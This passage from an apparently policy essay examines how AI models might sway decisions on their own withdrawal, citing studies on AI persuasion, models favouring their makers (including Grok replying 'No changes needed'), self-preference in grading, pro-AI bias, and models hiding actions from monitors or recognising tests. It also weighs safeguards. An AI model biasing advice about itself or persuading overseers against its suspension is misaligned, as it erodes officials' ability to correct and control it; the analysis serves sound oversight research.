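| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead in persuasion seems to come mostly from the amount it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods.

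Persuading officials to keep an AI system differs from persuading people about politics. The participants talked with a model for about 14 minutes about a subject that many had not thought much about, and nothing depended on their answer. An official can consult colleagues and hear the other side, and may have to defend the decision in court. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that research on AI persuasion has mostly concerned public policy and used samples from the US and UK. Researchers had also instructed the models in the political experiments to persuade, so the results do not suggest that a model in ordinary use would start campaigning for itself.

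Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. Expertise may therefore protect officials less than they expect. The researchers also mention the risk that an AI with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit it.

A model could also influence officials through the public. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested conversations in which a model tried to get people to sign one of eight real British petitions, and found sizeable effects. Supporters of GPT-4o circulated petitions too. In the 2026 experiments with fundraisers, participants who had talked to AI gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had talked to a professional.

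When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is less reassuring for withdrawal than for elections several months away, because officials may make an emergency decision within a day and a regular user may talk to the model again tomorrow.

### Advice from an interested party

Wu had too many posts to read by hand, so he used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the posts were about, to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results, and a person who checked 200 posts agreed moderately to well with a majority of five models on the main reasons. But a government deciding whether to withdraw a model could easily use that model or a related one to review the evidence, with thousands of incident reports to summarise and the model already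 installed on its staff's computers.

There is fairly good evidence that some models favour their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for their views in 25 ways. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were less critical of their own company than of the others, but those from Alibaba, Meta and Google were not. On a scale where 1 would mean total favour to a model's own maker and total hostility to its rivals, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04.

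One exchange came close to a decision about withdrawal. Researchers showed xAI's Grok a post about the model looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a political question. When they asked how they should change their dealings with xAI, Grok's answer began "No changes needed."

At all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest models were the least biased. Developers may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested. Finke and Casper could not tell whether companies had trained their models to protect the company deliberately, had done so by accident, or had produced models that developed the tendency on their own. Deliberate training would be ordinary corporate advocacy carried out through a model, and disclosure rules could deal with it. A tendency that models developed on their own would be much harder to regulate,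 because no one at the company would have anything to disclose.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same bias in practical advice by asking models identical questions with only the company's name changed. In one question, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the figure. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Google's Gemini had a slight bias against Google.

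The grading test is closest to what a safety assessor does. Programming agents marked answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets. Telling the agents to mark fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

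Investments, news stories and exam marks are still quite different from the question of whether a model should itself be removed. The biases were also often small, and a small bias changes a decision only in close cases. Suppose officials withdraw any model that scores above 50 out of 100 for risk, and biased advice lowers every score by four points. The bias changes the outcome only for models whose true score is between 50 and 54. But nobody could detect it from a single report, because it shows up only when researchers compare many answers.

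Evidence that models prefer their own writing is mixed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused bias with quality, since a good model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found a preference, which was stronger when the judging model recognised an answer as its own. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no preference for a model's own text over that of other models. Its title suggests that models may share a liking for AI-written text in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly put AI first.

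A bias towards one company would matter most if officials were considering withdrawing a single model, but a bias towards AI in general would matter more if they were considering withdrawing advanced AI as a class, because every model they could consult would have the same conflict of interest.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is for people to decide on removal without the system's help. They would write the assessment themselves, and anyone who used AI for part of it would record which model they used and what they used it for. This could be slow because a hosted model may produce millions of conversations a day, and investigators who refused all AI assistance might miss the fault they were looking for. A reasonable compromise is to let AI search for evidence that people can check, such as a particular log entry, but not weigh that evidence or recommend a decision.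 Checking these results would not reveal what the search had missed, so investigators would also need to read a random sample of conversations themselves.

They could also use a model from another company, as Finke and Casper suggest for research on political subjects, and hide the names of the models being assessed. Hiding the names should work well against the grading bias that Betley and colleagues found, because the labels caused it, but it would not help if a model recognised its own style. Another company's model may also share the faults of the one it is checking, as Goel and colleagues' work on AI judges suggests, and that company could gain from a competitor's withdrawal.

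Limiting the length of AI-written submissions would address the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Officials could accept ten pages from each side and require a source for every claim. But technical evidence sometimes needs more than ten pages, and an AI restricted to the length of human arguments still matched some of the world's best debaters.

Governments and developers can set the criteria for withdrawal before release, when no one is yet attached to the model or dependent on it. The criteria might require a developer to suspend a model that hides its actions from a monitor, and specify which test would show this. But nobody can list every hazard in advance, and developers may train models to pass the published test without removing the danger behind it. Officials under pressure can also waive their own rules. Making suspension automatic once a model meets the criteria,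 and requiring public reasons for any exception, would help. Automatic suspension makes mistaken suspensions more likely, which is acceptable if they last a few days but not if a hospital must go months without a model it relies on.

Users need a hearing that does not depend on who protests loudest. A regulator could ask a random sample of users what they would lose, and give officials this evidence separately from the evidence on safety. Early notice and help with moving to another model would probably reduce the anger that Lai found among people who felt forced to switch. In an emergency there may be no time for this, and if the model's weights are public, early notice also gives people time to copy them. Some would also object that separating the two kinds of evidence treats users' attachment as a problem to manage, when users may know things about the model that testers don't.

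A suspended model might have a moral claim, so its developer should keep the weights and record the model's stated preferences. Someone other than the officials deciding on safety should conduct the interview, so that a persuasive model cannot influence those officials in private. Anthropic describes keeping weights as a small, low-cost step, and for most models it is. But if a model could help someone build a weapon, the stored file is a hazard, because a thief or a later owner of the company could run it. The developer might then have to delete the weights without knowing whether it was destroying anything that mattered morally.
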